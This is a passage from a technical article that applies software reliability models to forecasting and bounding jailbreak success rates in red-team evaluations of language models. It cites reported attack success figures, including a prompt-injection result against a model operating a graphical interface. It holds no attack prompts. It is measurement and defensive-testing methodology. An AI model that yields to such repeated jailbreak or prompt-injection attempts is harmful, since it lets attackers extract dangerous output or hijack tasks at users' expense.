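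They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries would contain the target sentence. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment was closer to an ordinary jailbreak test. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time.

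These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users do not adapt to the model's refusals. The forecasts can also vary a good deal between test sets, because only ten queries determine the line.

### Signs that a forecast is failing

A tester can check a forecasting method on budgets already measured, for example by fitting it to the first ten attempts per goal and forecasting the result at 100. If the forecast is too low there, it will probably be too low at 10,000, and by more. The tester can also refit $\alpha$ as attempts accumulate. If the Beta model is correct, the estimates should scatter around one value, so a steady rise suggests the real curve is steeper than the forecast.

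Statistical tests of fit predict forecast errors less reliably. Feng and colleagues found that the Beta distribution passed their test in nine of twelve combinations. Their largest forecast error, 6 points, came from a combination with a borderline result, while the two clear failures had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points.

When the curve flattens unexpectedly, the first things to check are repeated answers and runs that stopped at a success later rejected, which caused the false plateau in Hughes and colleagues' results. The plateau may also be real if some goals are unbreakable. A Beta distribution cannot represent such goals because it always predicts that success will approach 100%. Feng and colleagues add a separate share of unbreakable goals to the distribution, but 100 attempts will not distinguish an unbreakable goal from one with a $p$ of 0.01%.

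If the curve steepens, the tester should check how many goals still contribute to it. Biroli trusted the local exponent only up to the budget at which a single goal made up half of the measured survivors. Beyond that budget, the curve mainly describes one goal, and someone needs to read the answers counted as successful attacks on that goal.

Fitting both a Beta and a log-normal distribution may be the most informative check. On the 3B model, Biroli found the two about equally accurate up to 300 attempts, but they diverged beyond that. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts could not have known which forecast was more accurate, and would have had to report both or make more attempts at the goals not yet broken.

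## Fitting a fault model in which every fault has its own rate

Software engineers used reliability growth models to make forecasts of this kind decades before anyone attacked a language model. These models can handle faults that appear only occasionally, because they already give each fault a rate at which it causes failures. Problems arise when a model gives every fault the same rate.

### One rate for every fault

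Jelinski and Moranda published the classic equal-rate model in 1972. A program starts with $n$ faults. Each causes failures at random, at the same average rate $\lambda$, and a programmer removes it the first time it does so. The chance that a given fault has caused a failure by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, so the expected number of faults found by then is

$$M(t)=n\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

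The team in the earlier example, whose finds started at 40 and halved each month, was using this model with $n = 80$. Each remaining fault had a 50% chance of appearing in any month.

The estimate of $n$ depends on how quickly discoveries slow down. If all faults have the same rate, discoveries slow only because fewer faults remain, so when the number found each month has halved, half of the faults are gone. If the rates differ, discoveries also slow because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. A tester who assumes equal rates when they differ will attribute the whole slowdown to there being fewer faults, and so underestimate how many are left.

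### How much fault rates differ

A tester has to see a fault cause more than one failure to measure its rate, but in ordinary debugging the programmer removes the fault after the first failure. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, solved this problem by debugging the same programs many times. They found that the rates of individual faults varied so widely that the result "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use".

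Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, continued the experiment at Boeing with more programs and programmers. They fed random inputs to a newly written program and compared its output with that of an established program for the same task. When the outputs differed, they recorded the error and corrected it. At the end of each debugging run, they restored the program's original errors and started again with new inputs. They did this 50 times for each program. They estimated each error's probability by dividing the number of times it had appeared by the number of executions in which it could have appeared.

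One of their programs had seven known errors:

| Error, from most to least frequent | Debugging runs in which it appeared, out of 50 | Estimated chance per execution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 46% |
| 2 | 50 | 44% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.050% |
| 6 | 49 | 0.035% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0006% |

The most frequent error was about 80,000 times as likely to appear in one execution as the rarest, though the estimate for the rarest depends on a single appearance. A team that debugged this program only once would almost certainly have missed the seventh error.

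The rates also depended on the inputs. In another program, one error had about a 1% chance of occurring per execution under one mix of inputs and never appeared in 50 debugging runs under a different mix. A fault's rate therefore depends on both the program and how it is used, just as a jailbreak's $p$ depends on more than the goal.

These were small programs by a handful of programmers, but The Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) lists three successful replications of the finding, which is unusual in software engineering. *An experiment in software reliability*, which tested radar-tracking programs for NASA, also found that individual faults had significantly different rates.

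For large commercial systems, the classic data come from Adams (1984), who studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. As Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, describe the data, the rates of the bugs ranged over several powers of ten, with roughly the same pattern in many different products. The density of bugs rose toward low rates, approximately as the rate to the power −1.5 at the high end and −1 at the low end. (They read Adams's tables differently from Adams, who reported a single power.)

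A density proportional to $1/\lambda$ puts as many bugs at failure rates between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. In work on software from 1995 and 1996, Brady and colleagues show that the failure rate of the whole system then falls only as $k/t$ for some constant $k$, even though each bug's chance of surviving $t$ tests falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues later made the same argument about jailbreaks.

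Mullen fitted a log-normal distribution to the fault rates of operating systems from IBM and Stratus. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that the log-normal fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own power law did. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, $\sigma$, was between 2.56 and 3.51 for seven products. If all faults had the same rate, $\sigma$ would be zero. The rates of the middle two-thirds of faults span a factor of about 170 when $\sigma$ is 2.56 and about 1,100 when it is 3.51.

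The difficulties of jailbreak goals can be just as spread out. The earlier example with 159 goals had a Beta distribution with $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4, which gives $\ln p$ a standard deviation of 2.65. This is within Mullen's range, although the Beta distribution has a longer tail of very hard goals.

Bishop and Bloomfield also suggest why failure rates might follow a log-normal distribution. A program reaches most of its code only after a series of branching decisions, so the chance of reaching a particular block is the product of the chances of taking each branch that leads to it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends toward a normal distribution. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, with 28 known faults. The execution rates of its blocks roughly followed a log-normal distribution, with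 a $\sigma$ of about 2.4, and the failure rates of the faults were close to what this distribution predicted.

The same argument does not directly apply to language models. The probability of any one answer is a product of token probabilities, but $p$ is the total probability of all the answers that a judge would count as harmful, and a sum of many products need not be log-normal. The resemblance to Biroli's log-normal results on jailbreaks may be a coincidence.

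### Miller's general model

Miller's models drop the assumption of equal rates and keep most of the rest. Each fault $i$ has its own rate $\lambda_i$. Until somebody removes it, the fault causes failures at random at that average rate, independently of the other faults. The programmer removes each fault at its first failure. The expected number of faults found by time $t$ is then the sum of the chances that each has appeared:

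$$M(t)=\sum_i\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)$$

Miller calls these exponential order statistic models. The time until each fault's first failure follows an exponential distribution. Order statistics are random values sorted by size, here the first-failure times from earliest to latest.

The assumptions are only approximate even for ordinary software. Miller cites NASA experiments in which a program with two bugs could fail more often than you would expect from their separate rates. The exponential distribution can also be wrong if the inputs change non-randomly over time or depend on earlier inputs. Both conditions apply to jailbreaks whenever an attacker learns from refusals.

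Miller's framework includes many older models as special cases. Each comes from a particular choice of rates:

| Model | Faults and their rates | Expected faults found by time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | $n$ faults, all with rate $\lambda$ | $n(1-e^{-\lambda t})$ |
| Goel–Okumoto | The same, but the number of faults is random, with mean $n$ | $n(1-e^{-\lambda t})$ |
| Littlewood | $n$ faults, with rates from a gamma distribution | $n\left[1-(1+t/\tau)^{-\alpha}\right]$ |
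| Musa–Okumoto | Unlimited faults, most with very low rates | $k\ln(1+t/\tau)$ |
| Power law (Duane, Crow) | Unlimited faults, with still more at very low rates | $a\,t^{c}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1 |

The gamma distribution in Littlewood's model is a flexible family for positive quantities, with a density proportional to

$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\tau\lambda}$$

Averaging a fault's survival chance, $e^{-\lambda t}$, over this distribution gives $(1+t/\tau)^{-\alpha}$, which leads directly to the formula in the table.

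The other models come from changing $\alpha$ in the same expression. If $\alpha$ grows while the average rate stays fixed, the distribution narrows until all faults have the same rate, which gives the Jelinski–Moranda model. Bishop and Bloomfield call this extreme the "spike" in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* and use it to derive a worst-case bound on a program's failure rate.

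At $\alpha$ = 0, the density near zero is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The total number of faults is then infinite, but most have rates so low that they rarely appear. This is the Musa–Okumoto model. With $\alpha$ between −1 and 0, there are even more faults with low rates. The power law is the limit of this case as $\tau$ approaches zero.

No program has infinitely many faults, and assuming so is a mathematical convenience. But it can be hard to tell from test results whether the number is finite. Miller points out that the models change smoothly as $\alpha$ passes through zero. If a program has a finite number of faults and a small positive $\alpha$, a model with infinitely many faults may fit its failure record better than the correct model does. A good fit during testing is therefore poor evidence that the estimated total is right, or even that there is a finite total to estimate.

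### The same equation for goals

Miller treats time as continuous in most of the work, but an appendix covers programs that process one input after another. If fault $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of causing a failure on each execution, the expected number of faults found in $N$ executions is

$$M(N)=\sum_i\left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right)$$

The same sum applies to attacks if $i$ stands for a goal instead of a fault and $p_i$ is the probability that one attempt at that goal succeeds. Each term is then the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts at the goal succeeds, and the sum is the expected number of goals broken after $N$ attempts at each. Dividing the sum by the number of goals gives the expected ASR@$N$.

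The continuous version gives the same values at whole numbers of attempts if each goal has the rate

$$\lambda=-\ln(1-p)$$

because $e^{-\lambda N}$ is then exactly $(1-p)^N$. For hard goals the rate and the probability are almost equal. A $p$ of 1% corresponds to a rate of 0.01005, and a $p$ of 50% to a rate of 0.69.

So fault models can represent failures that happen with some probability, and a tester does not have to decide whether a 1% goal counts as one flaw or a hundredth of one.

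The Beta mixture that Feng and colleagues used for jailbreaks is the counterpart of Littlewood's model for attempts that come in whole numbers. Littlewood's model averages $e^{-\lambda t}$ over a gamma distribution, and the Beta mixture averages $(1-p)^N$ over a Beta distribution. The surviving fraction eventually falls in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$ in Littlewood's model and $N^{-\alpha}$ in the Beta mixture.

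The two curves can be almost identical. With $n$ = 159, $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\tau$ = 3.71, Littlewood's formula matches the expected number of broken goals in the earlier example to within a tenth of a goal at every budget.

The Beta mixture and Littlewood's model also describe what survives in the same way. After $N$ attempts, the unbroken goals in the Beta mixture still follow a Beta distribution, with $\beta$ increased by $N$. In Littlewood's model, a period of debugging increases $\tau$ by the length of that period. Miller suggests reading $\tau$ as a measure of earlier debugging, so a program with a large $\tau$ would resemble one already tested for a long time.

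### A shape that every curve must have

Some features of the curve do not depend on the choice of distribution. If each item has a fixed probability, each further attempt must on average break fewer goals than the one before. The size of that decline must also shrink with each attempt, and so on without end. Such a sequence is completely monotone. Miller proves that the models' failure rates are always completely monotone, and that essentially any completely monotone failure rate could come from some set of fault rates.

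A tester can use this to check the assumption that the probabilities are fixed. If later attempts break more goals per attempt than earlier ones, by more than chance can explain, the probabilities have changed during the test. For example, the attacker may have learned from earlier answers, or the vendor may have updated the model.

It also lets us smooth a curve without choosing between a Beta and a log-normal distribution. In *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics*, Miller describes a method, developed with Sofer, that finds the completely monotone sequence closest to the observed failure rates. The method works within the range of the data. Beyond that range, many different curves satisfy the same condition, and Miller concludes that relying on any single family of models is hard to justify and that expecting accurate predictions very far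 into the future is unreasonable.

Miller recommends judging models by their predictions, because a model can pass standard tests of fit and still predict badly. Keiller and Littlewood's method compares past predictions with what happened next and, if they were consistently too high or too low, corrects later ones. The corrected predictions were usually better. Someone forecasting ASR could try the same correction, since nine of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low.

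### What equal rates do to the estimate

The example with 159 goals shows how badly an equal-rate model can go wrong. Suppose a tester knows only that 65 goals broke within 10 attempts and 117 within 100. Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda formula to these two figures gives a probability of about 7.7% per attempt and a total of 117 breakable goals. By this estimate, the other 42 goals are safe, but 25 of them will break by 1,000 attempts and another 10 by 10,000.

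The estimate is 117 because, at 7.7% per attempt, hardly any goal would survive 100 attempts. The model can't represent a goal that breaks only once in several thousand attempts, so it treats a goal that has survived that many attempts as unbreakable.

More testing changes the estimate but doesn't fix the problem, because at each stage the tester would still report that the search was complete. If the tester refits the formula to the results at 100 and 1,000 attempts, the estimated total is 142, which is the number already broken by 1,000 attempts. Refitting at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts gives 152.

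Models with unlimited faults make the opposite mistake. The next table shows three fault models, each matched to the same results at 10 and 100 attempts:

| Attempts per goal | Goals broken in the example | Equal rates | Musa–Okumoto | Power law |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 36 |
| 10 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 100 | 117 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 142 | 117 | 171 | 212 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 117 | 224 | 383 |

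The Musa–Okumoto and power-law forecasts soon exceed 159, which is impossible because the list has only 159 goals. A tester who collected jailbreaks without a fixed list, and had found 65 and then 117, could not rule out the forecasts this way. Depending on the model, the same two counts are consistent with a total of 117, a total of 159, or no limit.

Results at other budgets would help to choose between the three models. After one attempt per goal, the models predict 9, 21 and 36 broken goals, against 14 in the example. The power law is clearly wrong at that budget, but the other two are harder to exclude because chance alone typically moves the count by three or four goals. A tester should therefore use the whole record of when each goal first broke, not just two points on the curve.

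### Two meanings of "power law"

Both fields use "power law" for a curve that is straight on logarithmic axes, but they apply it to different quantities. In software reliability it usually describes the number of faults found so far, which grows as $t^{c}$ without limit. In the jailbreak literature it describes the share of a fixed list that remains unbroken, which falls as $N^{-b}$ toward zero.

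The density of items with very low rates determines both how the share of survivors falls and how the number of items found grows. If that density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}$ and $\alpha$ is positive, the number of items is finite and the share of survivors falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the number of items is infinite, so the share of survivors is undefined, and the number found grows as $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the number found grows as the logarithm of $t$, so each tenfold increase in testing finds about the same number of new faults.

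Some jailbreak curves look logarithmic over the range that researchers have measured. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues found a rise in ASR of 19 percentage points from 100 to 1,000 attempts and 20 from 1,000 to 10,000, much as the Musa–Okumoto model would predict. At 20 points per tenfold increase in attempts, ASR on their list of 159 goals would reach 100% at about three million attempts per goal, so the curve has to flatten by then. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gains had already shrunk from 22 points to 15.

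Nagel's experiments found a related pattern in which each correction divided a program's failure rate by roughly the same factor. Miller describes this as a set of fault rates in which each is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The Musa–Okumoto model approximates such rates well. According to Miller, Migneault at NASA successfully used a model with rates of this kind to predict the appearance of bugs not yet seen.

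Mistaking one power law for the other can produce large errors. In the example, the number of broken goals grows by a factor of 1.8 between 10 and 100 attempts. A tester who extends that growth as a power law forecasts 383 broken goals at 10,000 attempts. Extending the power law for unbroken goals instead, from 42 at 100 attempts with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, correctly gives about 7 at 10,000. But this calculation requires the number of goals on the list, and fault models exist because nobody knows how many faults a program has.

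### A goal is not a fault

Although the equations match, a goal is not a fault. The tester writes the list of goals before the test and can make it longer at will, while a fault exists in the system whether or not anyone has listed it. When a Beta mixture is fitted to 159 goals, that total is an input set by the tester rather than a finding about the model under attack.

One weakness in a model may let an attacker achieve several goals, and several weaknesses may each let an attacker achieve the same goal. If two independent weaknesses each give an attacker a 1% chance per attempt at the same goal, the test measures a $p$ of about 2% for that goal. The attack curve does not distinguish these two weaknesses from a single weakness with a 2% chance. Repairing one of the two would leave $p$ at 1%.

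Weaknesses shared by several goals make the count vary more, but they don't change the expected curve. Expected values add up whether or not the goals are related, so the formula for $M(N)$ still holds as long as the attempts at each goal are independent. If ten goals depend on one weakness, attacks on them will tend to all succeed against one model and all fail against another, so a confidence interval that treats the 159 goals as independent will be too narrow.

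Time is also measured differently than in ordinary software testing, where one random input can reveal any of the faults, so a single count of inputs serves for all of them. In a jailbreak test, each attempt is aimed at one goal, and $N$ counts the attempts at each goal. Reaching $N$ = 100 on 159 goals takes up to 15,900 attempts. A tester who makes more attempts at some goals than at others has to put each goal's number of attempts into the formula.

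The other difference, fault removal, matters less here because the curve of first successes is the same with or without it. Miller's programmer repairs each fault at its first failure, whereas a jailbreak tester usually leaves the model unchanged and records the first success. Leaving the model unchanged also makes measurement easier, because a tester can attack the same goal repeatedly. Nagel's team could repeat their tests only by restoring the original program.

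### Measuring each fault after finding it

The time when a fault first appears is as noisy a measure of its rate as the first success is of a goal's difficulty. Mitchell (2001), in *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing*, proposed a model that does not rely on these times. Testers find faults by whatever method works best, then analyze each one to estimate how often it would cause a failure in normal use. The model uses these estimated rates as its data, so how testers found each fault no longer matters.

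Mitchell's testers start with inputs typical of normal use, which expose the frequent faults quickly. They then switch to directed testing, which deliberately looks for faults and is faster once only rare ones remain. In Mitchell's experiments, the estimates were at least as good as those of existing models and needed fewer test cases. Li, Zhang and Lu (2010) extended the method and recommended a log-normal distribution for the fault rates.

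This idea suits red-teaming, where an expert may find a jailbreak by hand without recording the number of tries. That shows the jailbreak exists, but not how easily an attacker would find it. A tester could then estimate $p$ by running a standard attack with the same goal a fixed number of times, which would put results from experts and automated attacks on the same scale. The estimate should exclude the attempts that led to the discovery, because including a search that stopped at a success would make it too high.

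The rarer the success, the more attempts it takes to estimate $p$. About 25 successes are enough for a standard error of 20% of $p$, which takes around 2,500 attempts when $p$ is 1% and around 250,000 when $p$ is 0.01%. If the standard attack fails every time on a goal that the expert broke by other means, the success rate of the expert's attack has to be measured separately.

Even with exact rates for every known jailbreak, a tester can estimate the number of unknown ones only by assuming how the rates are distributed and which part of the distribution the search has covered. If experts tend to find unusual weaknesses and automated attacks tend to find common ones, the combined collection is not a random sample of either kind.

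## Stating what remains possible when no attempt succeeds

In many tests, every attempt fails on some goals, and sometimes on all of them. The forecasts described earlier handle such goals by assuming a distribution of difficulty. Without that assumption, a tester can still say how large $p$ might be, but the claim is weaker.

### Three hundred failures at one goal

The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5% when

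$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the success probability $p$ is below about 1%, because if $p$ were above 0.99%, fewer than one such test in twenty would end without a success. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) gives the same limit for failure-free software tests, along with $4.61/n$ for 99% confidence and $6.91/n$ for 99.9%.

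The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that $p$ is below 1% for this particular goal. That chance depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

If $p$ is just below 1%, an attacker is still nearly certain to succeed within 1,000 further attempts. However many attempts have failed, if $p$ is at the 95% upper limit, repeating the same test would produce at least one success 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need to see about 58,000 attempts fail in a row.

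The limit also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed. If those were independent attempts at one goal, $p$ was below about 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

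A record of no successes may also reflect a weak attack or a poor judge. If the judge recognizes only half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on $p$ doubles. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends checking the attack by trying it on a model known to be capable of the harmful behavior. Suppose a whole attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

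### Adding up failures at different goals

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 159 goals and all 15,900 fail. It is tempting to put 15,900 into the formula and report that $p$ is below 0.019%. That is correct for each goal only if all the goals are equally hard. Otherwise, the chance of seeing no successes is approximately

$$e^{-100\,(p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_{159})}$$

The record therefore limits only the sum of the 159 probabilities, which is at most about 3%. Their average is below 0.019%, but one goal could have a $p$ of almost 3% if the others were close to zero. An attacker who picked that goal would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. If all the goals instead had equal probabilities that added up to 3%, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed on about 27 of them.

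The pooled figure is useful for judging how often one attempt at a randomly chosen goal would succeed. An attacker who looks for the goal the model resists least could succeed more often.

More often, attempts succeed on some goals and never on others. The tester can calculate a separate upper limit on $p$ for each goal with no successes, but with a long list some of these limits will be too low. If 100 goals all had a $p$ of 3%, about five would have no successes in 100 attempts each, and each of those five would get a limit of 2.95%, which is below the true value.

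Many evaluations send each prompt only once. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the result puts its average rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce that result 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

These figures assume independent prompts. If prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the effective number of prompts by 3.4. The 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires repeating the whole campaign from the start.

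### The worst case for the next attempt

The worst-case bound that Bishop and Bloomfield published in 1996 relies on the fact that a fault can cause failures after a test only if it survived the test, and it does not use the record of successes. A frequent fault is unlikely to survive, and a rare one seldom causes failures afterward, so the worst case is a fault with a rate somewhere in between.

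A fault with rate $\lambda$ survives a test of length $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $(1-\lambda t)e^{-\lambda t}$, which is zero when $\lambda = 1/t$. At that rate, the contribution is $1/(et)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, and no other rate gives a larger one. A program that starts with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate after the test of at most

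$$\frac{N}{et}$$

This holds for any set of fault rates, provided that the rates stay constant and programmers correctly remove each fault at its first failure.

In a jailbreak test, $N$ is the number of goals on the list, and the tester counts only the first success on each goal instead of removing faults. With 159 goals and 100 attempts at each, the bound is $159/(100e)$, or about 0.58. If the tester makes one more attempt at every goal, the expected number of goals achieved for the first time is at most about 0.58.

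The expected number reaches the bound only if every goal has a $p$ of about 1%. When difficulties vary, most goals are either easier and already broken, or harder and unlikely to break on the next attempt. In the earlier example with 159 goals, the expected number was 0.16, a little over a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about four times too high for faults spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five powers of ten.

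### Attackers with larger budgets

An expected 0.58 goals sounds reassuring, but it covers one more attempt at each goal, and an attacker may make thousands. The chance that a goal survives $T$ attempts and then falls by attempt $rT$ is approximately

$$e^{-\lambda T}-e^{-\lambda rT}$$

This is largest when $\lambda T=\ln r/(r-1)$, where it equals

$$r^{-1/(r-1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The result is equivalent to a formula from Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, for the chance that a program runs without failure for a further period. After a test of 100 attempts per goal, it gives:

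| Attacker's total attempts per goal | $r$ | Worst value of $p$ | Largest expected share of goals that survive the test and then fall | Out of 159 goals | In the earlier example |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 2 | 0.69% | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.26% | 70% | 111 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05% | 95% | 150 | 35 |

Without further assumptions, we can learn almost nothing from a test with 100 attempts per goal about how many goals an attacker with 10,000 attempts at each would achieve. If every attempt had a success probability $p$ of 0.05%, about 95% of the goals would see no success in the test, but the attacker would achieve nearly all of them.

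The percentages in this table are expectations fixed before the test begins, so they don't apply to a goal that has already survived 100 attempts. At a $p$ of 0.69%, half of the goals fall during the first 100 attempts and half of the rest during the next 100, which gives the 25% in the table. But a goal that has survived the first 100 attempts has a 50% chance of falling in the next 100 at that $p$, and a higher chance if $p$ is higher. A tester who has seen no successes therefore cannot conclude that at most a quarter of the goals would fall if the budget doubled.

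To draw a conclusion from the absence of successes, a tester can use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believes about $p$ before the test, and updates it with the results. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their method with a Bayesian formula by Littlewood and Strigini that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After $T$ attempts without a success, the chance that the goal also survives another $t$ is

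$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

If 100 attempts at a goal have all failed, this formula gives a 50% chance of a success by attempt 200, 90% by attempt 1,000 and 99% by attempt 10,000. The test supports these figures, but a different prior would give different ones.

### The limits of testing for very low rates

Miller argued in 1988 that testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough for some uses. Aviation rules treated a catastrophic failure as "extremely improbable" if its rate was about one in a billion per flight hour. That rate makes sense for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly up to 10 hours a day for 30 years, because one would expect only 0.1 such failures in the fleet's roughly 100 million flight hours. But establishing the rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) of testing without a failure. The software's failure rate would also have to be far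 below the target for it to have a good chance of passing.

Prior evidence helps less than one might hope. In one of Miller's examples, an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect and gives a 1% chance to a flaw that causes one failure per million runs. After 100,000 clean runs, the chance that the flaw exists has fallen only to 0.91%. After a million it is 0.37%, and after ten million it is negligible. Testing changes the estimate little until it has run longer than the flaw takes, on average, to appear. Miller concludes that an assessor who already considers the software good enough needs no data, while one who is not quite convinced needs an enormous amount.

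A program can send jailbreak attempts much faster than aircraft accumulate flight hours, so testing can rule out smaller values of $p$, but there is still a limit. If $p$ for a goal is one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 attempts will all fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when $p$ is far below $1/n$, the measured rate is almost always zero, whether $p$ is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

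A tester with access to the model's internals may be able to do better than plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and regularly shift effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare outcome. They choose those answers using signals from inside the model, and use weights to correct for the uneven effort. This improves on plain sampling in their tests, but a tester who can see only the model's answers cannot use those signals.

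### Starting from the least favorable belief

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses the problem of choosing a prior, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% sure that $p$ is at most one in 100,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method calculates the result from the one that gives the least support to the final claim.

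Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that $p$ is at most a larger value $b$. The least favorable prior puts all the good cases at $\varepsilon$, where a clean test is least likely for them, and all the bad cases just above $b$, where a clean test is most likely for them. After $n$ attempts without a success, the confidence that $p$ is at most $b$ is at least

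$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\theta$ = 75%, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001% and $b$ = 0.01%, this gives 88% after 10,000 attempts without a success and 98% after 30,000. A different assessor might not accept the initial 75%, but can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the pessimism of a flat prior deceptive. A flat prior treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the average $p$ starts at 50%. But it puts so much weight on high values that a short test with no failures rules out most of them, and confidence rises quickly.

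Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean tests an assessor needs to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 runs will also succeed. With the flat prior, the assessor needs 4,602. A conservative analysis that uses only the probability that the flat prior assigns to each of three ranges of $p$ requires 46,861, about ten times as many.

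Conservative Bayesian inference makes the assumptions explicit and prevents a prior chosen for convenience from influencing the result unnoticed. Miller's argument still applies, because strong claims still require either long tests or strong prior evidence. For a language model, it is also unclear what evidence would justify being 75% sure that a goal's $p$ is below one in 100,000 before anyone has tested it.

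### When the attempts may not be independent

All the calculations so far assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model an assessor who doubts this. Their model has one parameter for the overall chance of failure and another for the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case of positive dependence, the tests either all fail or all pass. A system with a $p$ of 0.01% would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many the assessor ran.

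A follow-up by Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, uses the values of $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ and $b$ in the example above. Adding a 5% prior belief in positive dependence to that example gives:

| Clean attempts | Least confidence that $p$ ≤ 0.01%, independence certain | Least confidence with a 5% belief in positive dependence |
|---:|---:|---:|
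| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

In the last column, confidence rises at first, peaks at about 90%, and then falls toward zero. Even a good goal with a $p$ of 0.001% has only a 5% chance of not breaking in 300,000 attempts. A test in which success is practically impossible for some unrelated reason would almost always show no successes, so the longer a record without a success gets, the more likely it is that the test is faulty.

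Salako and Zhao suggest two reasons why a test might find no failures even when failures are possible: the test cases may be easier than typical ones, or the check on the output may miss failures. Jailbreak testers have met similar problems, such as judges that miss a whole category of harm and stored attempts that are copies of one another. Running more attempts of the same kind would not reduce the doubt, but counting distinct answers and testing the judge on known harmful ones would.

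The confidence does not collapse if $p$ is exactly zero in the good cases, because even an endless clean record would then be unsurprising. With a 75% prior chance of zero, the last column would level off at about 94%. Strigini and Povyakalo show a similar benefit for predictions that assume independence. If there is a 50% prior chance that $p$ is exactly zero and the first test is clean, an equally long second test has at least an 83% chance of also being clean, whatever $p$ might be otherwise.

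### Why the probability is rarely exactly zero

A simple safety program may have no faults. Salako and Zhao argue that this is possible for some nuclear protection systems, but that software for self-driving cars, which relies on machine learning, cannot be expected to be fault-free.

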